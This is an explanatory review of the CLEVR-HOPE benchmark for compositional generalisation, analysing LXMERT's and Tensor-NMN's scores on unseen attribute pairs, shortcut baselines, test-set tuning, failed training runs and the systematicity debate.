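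Teney and colleagues showed how much this can matter on VQA-CP, a collection of questions about photographs in which the common answers differ between training and testing. VQA-CP has no official validation set either, and most researchers had used its test set to choose their models. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a model with a penalty for giving the right answer when shown the wrong image, and chose the strength of the penalty by the test score. Test accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on questions like those in training fell from 64.7% to 54.2%, so the improvement was specific to that test.

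Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters on the original CLEVR rather than on a validation set taken from the training data, which would contain no rubber cylinders. They kept CLEVR's validation and test images out of CLEVR-HOPE to prevent overlap. The original CLEVR does contain rubber cylinders, but a few hyperparameters can carry only very little information about that pair.

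The larger drawback is that the best settings for familiar data may be quite different from those for an unfamiliar test, so a model tuned on ordinary CLEVR may do worse on rubber cylinders than it could. Only convention stops researchers from tuning on the test sets.

### Reused images

To reduce computation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues use many of the same images for several pairs and take some of the training images from CLEVR's training set. CLEVR alone could not have supplied enough training images, because only about a third of its 70,000 lack a rubber cylinder, on the same assumptions about scene size as above.

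An image with a rubber cylinder may therefore appear in the training set for "brown sphere". This isn't a problem, because a separate model trains on each set, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues made sure no image appears in both training and testing. The two minimal tests for a pair also share images that don't show that pair, so the same picture of a metal cube can go with a question about rubber cylinders in one test and a question about metal cubes in the other.

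Because of this sharing, the 29 sets of scores are not fully independent, and an image that is unusually hard to interpret could lower several of them at once.

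## What a score must beat before it counts as systematicity

A model can score 75% on CLEVR-HOPE's minimal unseen-pair test without combining a material with a shape. Accuracy is therefore evidence of systematicity only if it beats what simpler rules would achieve on the same test and is reported alongside a fair seen-pair score.

### Several ways to score 75%

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mark 75% on their plots, the score a model would get by always answering "no", but other faulty rules also score 75%. The table gives an example with one group of four images and the question "Are there any rubber cylinders?"

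| Object in the image | Combines both attributes | Always "no" | Material only | Shape only | Memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber cylinder | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Metal cylinder | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Rubber cube | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Metal cube | no | no | no | no | no |
| Score | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Shortcuts such as always answering "no", reading only the material or reading only the shape let a model answer many test items correctly without combining the attributes.

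The last column shows a model that has in effect stored a list of the pairs in its training data. It answers "yes" only when the question names a pair on the list and the image shows that pair. "Rubber cylinder" isn't on the list, so the model answers "no" to all four images and scores 75%. It scores 100% on the seen-pair test, where every pair is on the list. A model that only memorises pairs should therefore show a gap of −25 points on the minimal tests.

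Scores between 75% and 100% are hard to interpret, because only one image in four calls for a "yes". Let *r* be the share of rubber cylinders to which a model correctly answers "yes", and *f* the share of the other images to which it wrongly answers "yes". Then

accuracy = 25% × *r* + 75% × (1 − *f*).

A model could score 80% by recognising only one rubber cylinder in five and never making a false match, which is close to memorisation. It could also score 80% by recognising every rubber cylinder but answering "yes" to about 27% of the other images.

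With "small rubber" as the held-out pair, pretrained LXMERT scored 99.99% on the minimal seen-pair test and 76.04% on the unseen pair, and the second score is very close to what memorisation predicts. The seen-pair score rules out a model that always answers "no" or always ignores one attribute. The unseen-pair score fits a memoriser, but it also fits a model that falls back on a single attribute when a phrase is new to it. Separate scores for the four kinds of image would distinguish the two, since a memoriser goes wrong on the small rubber object and the other model goes wrong on an object that shares one attribute with it. A stricter option would be to count a group only when all four answers are right, which would give every faulty rule in the table a score of zero.

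### How the gap can mislead

The systematicity gap, unseen-pair accuracy minus seen-pair accuracy, can be close to zero if the model handles new pairs well or if it handles all pairs poorly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained each model on different amounts of data, and their results include some clear examples. They call the 2017 program-based model Tensor-NMN.

| Model, held-out pair and test | Training examples | Seen pairs (%) | Unseen pair (%) | Gap (points) |
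|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT from scratch, rubber cylinder, complex | 25,000 | 51.87 | 51.24 | −0.63 |
| LXMERT from scratch, rubber cylinder, complex | 560,000 | 96.25 | 85.12 | −11.13 |
| Tensor-NMN, large rubber, minimal | 100,000 | 41.39 | 72.76 | +31.37 |
| Tensor-NMN, large rubber, minimal | 560,000 | 99.78 | 77.03 | −22.75 |

With little training data, LXMERT had almost no gap between its scores on the two rubber cylinder tests, but only because it got about half the questions wrong on both. More data widened the gap by more than ten points but raised accuracy on the unseen pair by 34 points, so ranking the two models by gap alone would favor the less accurate one.

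Tensor-NMN did worse on both tests than a model that always answers "no". Its gap of +31 points looks even better, but it does not show that the model recognised large rubber objects more easily than the objects it had seen.

When the attributes are size and material, every group in the seen-pair test lacks the image that shows the held-out pair. A model that always answers "no", ignoring both the image and the question, therefore scores about 67% on seen pairs and 75% on the unseen pair, a gap of +8 points.

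Averaging over several runs can hide part of the gap between seen and unseen pairs. When the held-out pair was "metal cube", three runs of the pretrained LXMERT on the full training set averaged 71.79% on the complex seen-pair test and 64.88% on the unseen-pair test. The gap was about −7 points, but the standard deviations were over 30 points. These figures are consistent with two runs that scored about 98% and 86% on the two tests, and one that failed to learn and scored about 20% and 22%. If so, the gap in the successful runs was about −11 points, and the failed run made the average gap smaller.

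The same gap can also mean different things on different tests. On the minimal tests, a model that only memorises would have a gap of −25, so a model with perfect accuracy on seen pairs and a gap of −10 has covered 60% of the distance from memorisation to full success. The complex tests have no such reference point. They mix many kinds of question with 28 possible answers, and a memoriser would get some questions right by luck or because the answer doesn't depend on the new pair. A gap of −10 on these tests could be a small part of the gap that memorisation would produce, or most of it.

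### The complex tests differ in more than novelty

The two complex tests also differ in which answers are correct, because in every item of the unseen-pair test the question names the held-out pair and the image shows it. The answer there to the plain question "Are there any rubber cylinders?" is always "yes", and the answer to "How many rubber cylinders are there?" is never zero. This would help a model inclined to answer "yes", while a memoriser would get every one of these questions wrong.

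Researchers could build a fairer comparison from a seen pair, with a rubber cube in every question and image, but rubber cubes might be easier to recognise than rubber cylinders. A cleaner control would give the same rubber cylinder test to a model that had seen rubber cylinders in training. That model's errors would reflect the difficulty of the test. Only the difference between its score and that of the model trained without rubber cylinders would reflect novelty.

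Marois and colleagues ran this control for CoGenT when they trained S-MAC on all 24 combinations. For CLEVR-HOPE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues publish accuracies only for models trained without the tested pair. The control would require no new training, because the model trained without brown spheres has already seen rubber cylinders. Researchers could give it the rubber cylinder test, leaving out any items that involve brown spheres.

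The pair "cyan cylinder" offers a partial substitute. The pretrained LXMERT scored 97.36% on its complex seen-pair test and 97.34% on its unseen-pair test. If naming and showing the pair every time made questions much harder, the model should have lost accuracy here too. That added difficulty therefore probably explains little of the model's 12-point loss on rubber cylinders, although the two tests probably differ somewhat more in crowding for rubber cylinders than for cyan ones.

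Even with the control, a model that had seen rubber cylinders during pretraining could still do well without generalizing to a new combination. Researchers also need a comparison model that receives the true properties of every object, so that they can separate errors of recognition from errors of reasoning.

### Choosing a model by its score on unseen pairs

CLEVR-HOPE has no validation set because tuning on an unseen-pair test would spoil it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how badly such tuning can distort results on VQA-CP, using a method that ignores the image. In VQA-CP, answers that are common for a given type of question in training tend to be rare in the test. The method counts how often each answer occurs with each question opening in the training data, then picks answers at random with those frequencies inverted, so that rare answers become likely.

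| Method | Yes-or-no questions, VQA-CP test (%) | Yes-or-no questions like those in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43 | 79 |
| The same model with its top answer struck out | 82 | 44 |
| Random guessing, inverted frequencies | 83 | 55 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes-or-no questions, where the best of them scored 73%. It also beat them all on questions with a number as the answer, scoring 49%, but got almost nothing right on the remaining questions.

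No one would seriously propose such a method, but Teney and colleagues argue that researchers can arrive at it by accident. If they keep whichever settings do best on the test, they will favour settings that happen to invert the training answers. Teney and colleagues also note that, because random guesses beat a trained model, a model may do best on the test before it has learned anything.

CLEVR-HOPE's minimal unseen-pair test has a comparable weakness. Every question contains the one phrase missing from training, and a quarter of the images show the one kind of object missing from training. A model that only memorised its training data, plus one extra rule, "answer yes when both the phrase and the object are unfamiliar", would score 100% without combining anything. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn this rule, because it contains no unfamiliar pairs, but repeated tuning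 on the test could reward it.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape, and withheld some combinations from training. From each training run, they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on the withheld combinations, and they were open about doing so. They wanted to give the models the most favourable conditions possible, to measure what the models were capable of rather than the quality of a selection method.

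Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the new combinations is defensible when the conclusion is that models fall short, because any other checkpoint would score no higher. It also does little harm when comparing training sets, as long as every model's checkpoint is chosen the same way. Uselis and colleagues largely use it for such comparisons.

The best score from several runs is much weaker support for a claim of success than the average, because noise makes the best score partly luck. Tensor-NMN averaged 88% on the minimal test for "cyan rubber", with a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs. Reporting only the best of those runs would make the model look considerably more systematic than it usually is. The scores on seen and unseen pairs should also come from the same checkpoint, since a checkpoint that does unusually well on new pairs may have lost accuracy on familiar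 ones.

Researchers could tune a model's settings on some of CLEVR-HOPE's held-out pairs and test it on others. Settings chosen this way might suit new combinations better than settings chosen on ordinary CLEVR.

### What a high score would prove

A model might pass all these checks and still not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn. They accepted that someone could build a network that represents "the girl loves John" whenever it represents "John loves the girl". They objected that nothing about such networks requires this, so a network with only one of the two abilities would be just as natural. They wanted a mechanism that explains why minds are always systematic.

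The only such mechanism they knew of was what they called a classical architecture, which builds complex symbols out of simpler ones and processes them according to how the parts fit together. They agreed that a network could implement a classical architecture, but said the explanation would then be the classical design.

By this standard, success on rubber cylinders alone means little. An architecture that guaranteed systematicity should show no gap in accuracy for any held-out pair or random seed. CLEVR-HOPE comes closer to testing this than CoGenT does, because researchers train the same architecture separately for each of 29 pairs. On the minimal unseen-pair tests, the pretrained LXMERT scored from 76% for "small rubber" to 100% for "cyan cylinder", excluding pairs on which a run failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this kind of unevenness from networks.

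Connectionists replied that the argument ruled out too much. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that the argument, as it stands, would show that no network can build meanings out of parts, not even one that implements a classical computer. Both sides agree that such a network can. Chalmers traces the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example, a network with one unit for each concept. That network can represent a combination only by switching on the units for its parts, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" get the same representation. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern across many units, and the pattern can change with the concept's role.

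Paul Smolensky's tensor products, one of the systems that Chalmers cites, achieve this by multiplication. Each concept has a vector, and so does each role. Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation written ⊗, gives a grid of numbers that ties the concept to its role. The system then adds the grids together:

John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved.

Exchanging John and the girl gives a different total, so the representation preserves who loves whom.

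Similarly, a model that only added up the properties in a CLEVR scene couldn't distinguish a rubber cylinder beside a metal cube from a metal cylinder beside a rubber cube. The complex tests can detect this failure, but the minimal tests can't, because their images contain a single object. A perfect minimal score therefore doesn't show that a model keeps track of which material belongs to which shape.

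Smolensky's method shows that a network can represent structure, which is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Chalmers concedes that distributed representations allow meanings to combine but don't guarantee it. Some commentators instead read the original argument as a claim that only classical systems can combine meanings this way. Chalmers objects that this claim assumes what it is supposed to prove. Several groups built networks to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they had succeeded.

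Part of the trouble was that people counted different achievements as systematicity. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) proposed three grades of systematicity, based on how new the test sentences are.

| Grade | What training includes | What the network must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Every word in every position it will occupy in the test | New combinations of those words |
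| Quasi | The same, with each word's positions covered by simple sentences | Also new sentences that contain other sentences |
| Strong | Some words in only some of their possible positions | Those words in positions where they never appeared |

Hadley applied the grades to a network by St. John and McClelland that learned to interpret sentences made from ten nouns and ten verbs. The network trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences and was tested on the other 250. It interpreted 97% of the test sentences correctly, although some pairings of agent and object never occurred in training.

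Hadley still counted this as only weak systematicity, because the network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Each noun appears in a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would have missed a noun in that position only if all 200 sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the test sentences were chosen at random.

Hadley thinks children do better. A girl at the zoo who has heard the word "otter" only in "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", using the new word as the subject of a sentence for the first time.

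Hadley's grades concern the positions of words, so they don't transfer exactly to pictures, but CLEVR-HOPE's questions clearly fall in the weak grade. Training questions use "rubber" to describe objects and "cylinder" to name them, and only the combination is new. A test nearer the strong grade would remove "rubber" from every training question while keeping it as an answer to questions about material. The model would then have to pick out objects with a word it had used only as an answer.

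Both higher grades of systematicity include the weak grade by definition, so a model that fails on rubber cylinders reaches none of the three. If it succeeds, it has reached only the weak grade.

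## How LXMERT was trained and what it scored on unseen pairs

LXMERT, the main model in the CLEVR-HOPE experiments, answered questions about some unseen pairs almost perfectly but lost more than 15 points on others. More training data made it more accurate overall but did not close the gap. How much these results reveal about systematicity depends on the model's input and on what its parts had learned before training on CLEVR-HOPE.

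### Regions, words and attention

LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is a transformer for images paired with sentences. Its design does not separate material from shape, and it has no counterpart to the filter and count functions in CLEVR's programs. It learns to answer from images, questions and answers alone.

Instead of raw pixels, LXMERT takes in the output of an object detector called Faster R-CNN, which picks out 36 rectangular regions of the image and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. A CLEVR scene has at most ten objects, and a minimal test image has only one, so many of the regions must overlap or show background. The detector is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the rest of the model trains.

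The regions come in no particular order, so LXMERT also needs to know where each one is. It processes the region's vector and the coordinates of its rectangle separately, rescales both results so that neither dominates, and takes the average:

region input = (appearance + position) / 2.

LXMERT splits the question into words and word fragments and gives each one a vector that reflects both the word and its place in the sentence. It also adds a special marker before the first word and later uses this marker to produce the answer.

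Attention then lets each vector draw on others. For the word "cylinder", the model computes a matching score *a* for every region, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the regions' vectors. The weight of region *j* is

weight of *j* = exp(*a*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*a*) over all regions.

If there were only two regions, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, so the word would take most of its new information from the first region.

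| Part of LXMERT | Layers | What each vector can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Language encoder | 9 | Words |
| Object-relationship encoder | 5 | Regions |
| Cross-modality encoder | 5 | Words and regions |

The last part contains the cross-attention. Each of its layers first exchanges information between the words and the regions, then again combines information among the words and, separately, among the regions. After the final layer, a classifier uses the opening marker's vector to choose one of CLEVR-HOPE's 28 answers.

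To answer "Are there any rubber cylinders?", the model has to check whether any single region fits both words. The detector makes this easier because one vector describes a whole object, so the model doesn't have to gather its colour, material and shape from different parts of the image.

### Pretraining on photographs

Tan and Bansal pretrained LXMERT on five tasks, using 9.18 million image-sentence pairs. The images were about 180,000 photographs from the public collections MS COCO and Visual Genome, and roughly a third of the sentences were questions.

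| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Masked words | Fill in words hidden at random, using the rest of the sentence and the image |
| Masked regions, features | Reconstruct the detector's vector for a hidden region |
| Masked regions, labels | Predict the label that the detector gave to a hidden region |
| Matching | Decide whether the sentence belongs to the image |
| Question answering | Answer a question about the image from a list of 9,500 answers |

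LXMERT's pretraining hid each word and each image region with a probability of 15%. Several of the pretraining tasks teach the model to connect attribute words with the visual features they describe. For example, if "red" is hidden in "a red kettle", it is hard to infer the color from the other words, so the model has to use the image.

Pretraining greatly improved LXMERT's accuracy on photographs. On NLVR², where the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, it scored 74.9% with pretraining and 50.9% without, about the same as guessing. On VQA questions, it scored 69.9% with pretraining and 65.1% without.

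However, this pretraining may have leaked some of CLEVR-HOPE's held-out pairs to LXMERT. Nine million sentences about everyday scenes almost certainly mention small red things and gray metal things, which are both held out. The phrase "rubber cylinder" is probably rare, but photographs show many matte cylindrical objects, such as mugs and candles.

The language model BERT, which was trained on a large body of text, is probably not a source of leakage here. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mention it as another possible source, and write that Tan and Bansal started LXMERT's language encoder from BERT's parameters. But Tan and Bansal describe starting their main model from random values, and a variant that started from BERT scored lower, at 70.1% on NLVR².

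### What the detector had learned

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, trained the detector that LXMERT uses. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on about 98,000 photographs from Visual Genome, in which people described objects and their attributes in their own words. Cleaning up these descriptions left 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes.

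The detector's 400 attribute classes came from people's descriptions of photographs, so it very probably learned the common colours, and perhaps words for size and material. The default settings for the version of LXMERT distributed by the company Hugging Face include the same 1,600 object labels and 400 attribute labels. Hugging Face also lists a training loss for predicting attributes, so LXMERT itself may have been trained to predict them during pretraining.

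Anderson and colleagues trained the detector on attributes by having a classifier predict an attribute from a region's vector and the correct object class. LXMERT receives only the vectors, not these predictions, but the training favoured vectors from which a classifier could predict attributes. The detector also learned each attribute from many kinds of object, which may have helped it to represent colour similarly across them. If so, any success on unseen pairs is partly due to the detector.

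The detector is a less likely explanation for LXMERT's failures. When the held-out pair was "rubber sphere", the pretrained LXMERT scored 99.87% on the minimal seen-pair test, which includes questions about rubber cylinders. The detector's vectors must therefore contain enough information to recognise a rubber cylinder, so when LXMERT does badly on rubber cylinders after training without them, the cause must be how it learned to use those vectors.

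### The pretrained version and the version trained from scratch

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues started one version of LXMERT from Tan and Bansal's pretrained parameters and the other from random values. The second version controls for leakage from pretraining, but not for leakage through the detector, because both versions use the same one. Preventing that would require a detector trained only on images without the held-out pair.

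They trained each version on sets of 25,000, 200,000 and about 560,000 examples, where an example is one image with one question. Each smaller set is part of the larger ones. At nine questions per image, the smallest set has about 2,800 images. With 29 held-out pairs, three set sizes and three random seeds, they trained each version 261 times.

| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each learning step) | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
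| Updates | 218,750 | 481,000 |
| Passes through 25,000 examples | 280 | 616 |
| Passes through 200,000 examples | 35 | 77 |
| Passes through 560,000 examples | 12.5 | 27.5 |

An update is one adjustment of the parameters, based on 32 examples. Within each version, every model trains for the same number of updates, regardless of the amount of data. A model trained on 560,000 examples therefore uses more distinct examples than one trained on 25,000, but doesn't train for longer.

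The two versions were trained with different numbers of updates and different learning rates, however, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The version trained from scratch scored 96.99% on the original CLEVR validation set after 700,000 updates and 95.47% after 481,000, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues chose the smaller number to save time.

### Accuracy rose but the average gap levelled off

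The table gives averages over all 29 held-out pairs, calculated from the published accuracies and gaps.

| Version | Training examples | Complex, seen pairs (%) | Complex, unseen pair (%) | Complex gap (points) | Minimal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 25,000 | 65.4 | 63.4 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Pretrained | 200,000 | 93.3 | 88.3 | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Pretrained | 560,000 | 92.9 | 87.7 | −5.2 | −7.8 |
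| From scratch | 25,000 | 50.5 | 50.0 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| From scratch | 200,000 | 88.5 | 82.8 | −5.7 | −4.3 |
| From scratch | 560,000 | 96.0 | 90.2 | −5.9 | −6.3 |

The gaps for 25,000 examples mean little because the models had barely learned the task. Comparing 200,000 with 560,000 examples is more informative. For LXMERT trained from scratch, the extra data raised accuracy by about 7.5 points on seen pairs and by almost as much on unseen pairs, so the gap barely changed. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that the complex gap levels off at a drop of 5 to 6 points.

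They also describe the minimal gap as levelling off at 6 to 8 points, but that is less clear. Between 200,000 and 560,000 examples, the gap widened by about 1.5 points for the pretrained version and by 2 points for the other. With only three amounts of data, it is hard to tell whether the gap had stopped widening.

After training on the full data, the gap on the minimal tests was also the larger of the two, even though these tests need no reasoning about other objects. Much of LXMERT's difficulty therefore seems to come from recognising the new combination, and crowded scenes and long questions can't fully explain it.

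Pretraining made LXMERT learn faster. With 25,000 training examples, the pretrained version was about 15 points ahead of the version without pretraining on complex questions about seen pairs. But when both were trained on the full data, the pretrained version's gap between seen and unseen pairs was only slightly smaller on the complex tests, and it was larger on the minimal ones. This suggests that leakage from photographs and captions was not the main reason for LXMERT's success on unseen pairs, because it should have given the pretrained version a clear advantage.

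For example, gray metal objects are common in photographs, yet the pretrained version averaged only 85.20% on the minimal unseen-pair test for "gray metal", compared with 95.67% for the version trained from scratch. Three runs of each are too few to show that pretraining lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

### How many pairs passed 75%

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues report that, with enough training data, over 93% of the combinations of model and held-out pair scored above 75% on the minimal unseen-pair test. These combinations include Tensor-NMN with six held-out pairs. They conclude that the models consistently show at least some systematicity.

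That conclusion is reasonable for most pairs, but the 75% bar is only what a memoriser would score. With a 90% bar, after training on the full data, the pretrained version would pass on 15 of the 29 pairs. The version trained from scratch would pass on 19, including all five combinations of colour and shape, where it scored at least 99.7%.

CoGenT also tests combinations of colour and shape. In Du and colleagues' comparison, LXMERT lost about 12 points between CoGenT's two conditions. On the complex tests of CLEVR-HOPE, where only one such pair is missing at a time, the pretrained version lost half a point on average. The tests differ in other ways too, but the smaller loss supports the suspicion that CoGenT makes models look less systematic than they would if only one pair were missing.

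### Rubber spheres and purple spheres

The averages hide large differences between pairs. These are some of the pretrained version's scores after training on the full data.

| Held-out pair | Complex, seen pairs (%) | Complex, unseen pair (%) | Complex gap (points) | Minimal, unseen pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple sphere | 97.27 | 97.43 | +0.16 | 100.00 |
| Red metal | 97.48 | 96.82 | −0.66 | 98.53 |
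| Large cylinder | 97.64 | 93.76 | −3.88 | 91.47 |
| Gray metal | 97.29 | 91.53 | −5.76 | 85.20 |
| Rubber cylinder | 97.35 | 85.46 | −11.89 | 79.31 |
| Rubber sphere | 97.45 | 81.17 | −16.28 | 82.83 |
| Small rubber | 97.69 | 79.62 | −18.07 | 76.04 |

Accuracy on seen pairs is almost the same in every row, so the gaps come almost entirely from the unseen pairs. Spheres are not difficult in themselves, since the model trained without purple spheres lost little or no accuracy on them, while the model trained without rubber spheres lost 16 points. Much of this variation follows the number of combinations that the two attribute types allow, but "red metal" and "gray metal" differ by five points although both combine a material with a colour.

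For "rubber sphere", more training data barely changed accuracy on the unseen pair. When the training set grew from 200,000 to 560,000 examples, the pretrained version's accuracy on complex questions about seen pairs rose from 95.13% to 97.45%. On questions about the unseen pair, it went from 81.14% to 81.17%.

For "rubber cylinder", more data even seems to have hurt on the minimal unseen-pair test, as the table shows.

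| Version | 200,000 examples (%) | 560,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90.25 ± 6.35 | 79.31 ± 2.58 |
| From scratch | 91.89 ± 3.47 | 80.42 ± 0.91 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs. The pretrained version's scores with 200,000 examples varied a lot, so its fall could be partly due to chance. But the version trained from scratch fell by about the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

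The change is larger than it looks, because a model that only memorised its training data would score 75%. If the pretrained model never mistook another object for a rubber cylinder, its scores imply that it recognised 61% of the rubber cylinders after training on 200,000 examples and only 17% after training on 560,000. Over the same range, its accuracy on the minimal seen-pair test rose from 99.61% to 99.99%.

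One possible explanation is that the model relies more on the easy rule "cylinders are metal" as this training set grows, because the added data contains more examples of the rule and no exceptions. If so, most of the new errors should involve rubber cylinders that the model failed to recognise.

On the complex unseen-pair test, however, the pretrained version's accuracy on rubber cylinders rose slightly, from 84.66% to 85.46%. In the version trained from scratch, accuracy on the minimal unseen-pair test fell for only 11 of the 29 pairs between 200,000 and 560,000 examples, in several cases by less than a point.

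### Runs that collapsed

Low averages for five held-out pairs make the pretrained version appear to get slightly worse between 200,000 and 560,000 examples in the table of averages, even on seen pairs. For those five, its average on the complex seen-pair test was about 70%, with a standard deviation of more than 36 points. For nearly all the others, the average was above 97% and the standard deviation was well below one point. The simplest explanation is that one run in three failed to learn the task for those five pairs.

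The published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate the scores of the individual runs. Suppose that two runs succeeded with the same score *a* and that one failed with a score of *b*. Then

average = (2*a* + *b*) / 3

standard deviation = (*a* − *b*) × √2 / 3.

These formulas give the estimates for "metal cube". The standard deviation was 36.61 points on the complex seen-pair test and 30.50 points on the unseen-pair test. By the second formula, the failed run scored an estimated 77.7 points below the other two on the complex seen-pair test. The first formula then gives the scores in the table.

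| "Metal cube", complex tests | Seen pairs (%) | Unseen pair (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each successful run | 97.7 | 86.4 | −11.2 |
| Failed run | 20.0 | 21.7 | +1.7 |
| Average of all three | 71.8 | 64.9 | −6.9 |

Including the failed run therefore shrinks the gap from 11.2 points to 6.9. This calculation assumes that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues divided by three when they computed the standard deviation. Dividing by two, as some researchers do for a sample of three, would put the successful runs at about 93% on seen pairs, well below the scores for other pairs.

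The same thing happened with four other pairs trained on the full data.

| Held-out pair | Published complex gap (points) | Estimated gap in the successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cube | −6.9 | −11.2 |
| Metal cylinder | −4.7 | −8.3 |
| Small cube | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Small brown | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Gray cube | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Leaving out the failed runs widens the pretrained version's average gap on complex questions only from 5.2 to about 5.7 points, because most pairs had no failed run, so the plateau remains. Without those runs, average accuracy on complex questions about unseen pairs no longer appears to decline, but rises from 89.8% with 200,000 examples to 91.8% with 560,000.

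At least some of the failed runs seem to have produced models that give the same answer to every minimal question. Accuracy in the run for "small brown" works out to about 74% on the minimal seen-pair test and 75% on the unseen-pair test, which fits a model that always answers "no". In the run for "metal cylinder", it works out to about 29% and 25% on the same tests, which fits a model that always answers "yes".

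The failed runs also lowered the number of pairs that passed 75%. On the full data, LXMERT averaged below 75% on the minimal unseen-pair test for only three pairs: "metal cylinder", "metal cube" and "small cube". All three results came from the pretrained version, and each included a failed run. The successful runs for these pairs scored an estimated 83%, 89% and 96%, respectively.

Failed runs can also make a pair look difficult when it isn't. In a figure caption, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues write that LXMERT often struggles with both seen and unseen pairs when the training data lacks a combination of material and shape. This is true for unseen pairs, but the poor results on seen pairs seem to come from the failed runs for "metal cube" and "metal cylinder". The version trained from scratch averaged more than 96% on the complex seen-pair test for all five combinations of material and shape.

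Eight of the pretrained version's 261 runs seem to have failed in this way, one of them with 25,000 examples and two with 200,000. None of the runs from scratch shows the same pattern. The pretrained version's learning rate was five times as high, which may have made its training less stable. Tan and Bansal had described fine-tuning LXMERT as "fast and robust", but they fine-tuned it on photographs, for only four passes through the data, at the same learning rate or a lower one.

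Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting each run separately, or by repeating any run that fails on seen pairs. A rule based only on seen pairs wouldn't favour models that happen to do well on the unseen pair. Repeating the five failed runs on the full data would have taken fairly little computing time. By the researchers' upper estimate, the experiments with the pretrained version took 24,000 hours of GPU time, or about 90 hours per run.

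### Repeating the test on newer models

LXMERT dates from 2019 and, excluding the detector, has 209 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that it was not among the strongest models even when they tested it. They argue that its gap is still informative because its accuracy on CLEVR-HOPE is high, and they recommend repeating the experiments on stronger models.

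When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues released CLEVR-HOPE, only their own paper had used it. They published the data and code, along with a page where other groups can list later results. A combination such as "rubber cylinder" is new only to a model whose training left it out, so repeating the test with a current model would require training it on the dataset's training sets as well as asking it the test questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues warn against using the dataset to judge the systematicity of models that haven't trained on those sets.

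## Variety of combinations in training versus amount of data

More training data did not close LXMERT's performance gap between seen and unseen attribute pairs, but the gap was much smaller for some pairs of attribute types than for others. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the gap was smaller when the two types allowed more combinations, which they call attribute diversity. They conclude that variety in the training data, rather than quantity, narrows the gap. The pattern is clear, but other factors change along with variety, and some of them could also explain it.

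### Gaps by attribute diversity

"Rubber cylinder" combines a material with a shape, so its attribute diversity is 2 × 3 = 6. The pairs in CLEVR-HOPE have a diversity of 4, 6, 16 or 24. These counts include the held-out pair, so the training data contains 3, 5, 15 or 23 combinations.

The table gives LXMERT's average gap on the complex tests, in percentage points.

| Attribute diversity | Pretrained, 200,000 examples | Pretrained, 560,000 examples | From scratch, 200,000 examples | From scratch, 560,000 examples |
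|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12.36 | −13.29 | −12.00 | −13.78 |
| 6 | −7.98 | −8.18 | −8.52 | −9.32 |
| 16 | −1.55 | −1.47 | −2.60 | −1.83 |
| 24 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −1.43 | −0.67 |

The order is the same in every column. The pretrained version's gap of −8.18 for a diversity of 6 is a little too small because of its failed runs. Without them, it would be about −9.1, close to that of the version trained from scratch. Tensor-NMN's gaps follow the same order, from −15.27 points for a diversity of 4 to zero for 24, although it was tested on only six pairs.

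The number of examples per combination can't explain this, because the gaps are smallest for pairs of colour and shape, which have fewer examples per combination. CLEVR picks the attributes of its objects at random, so each of the three remaining combinations of size and material makes up about a third of the training objects, while each of the 23 remaining combinations of colour and shape makes up only about 4%.

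The table also shows that the effect of more data depends on diversity, even though the average gap levels off. In the version trained from scratch, more data halved the gap for a diversity of 24 and widened it for a diversity of 4. The contrast is sharper on the minimal tests, where the gap went from −1.93 to −0.06 for a diversity of 24 and from −7.73 to −14.23 for a diversity of 4. More data may therefore narrow the gap for a model that sees many combinations and widen it for one that sees few. The pretrained version supports only the claim about models that see few combinations, since its gaps on the minimal tests widened for diversities of 4 and 6 but barely changed for the other two.

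### Every diverse pair includes a colour

Colour has eight values in CLEVR, and no other attribute type has more than three, so the pairs with a diversity of 16 or 24 are the only ones that include colour. The small gaps for these pairs could therefore result from models finding colour easy to separate from other attributes, rather than from the pairs' diversity.

Averages for each combination of attribute types, calculated from the published accuracies of the version trained from scratch, show how neatly the pairs divide.

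| Attribute types | Attribute diversity | Complex gap at 560,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | −13.8 |
| Material and shape | 6 | −11.3 |
| Size and shape | 6 | −7.3 |
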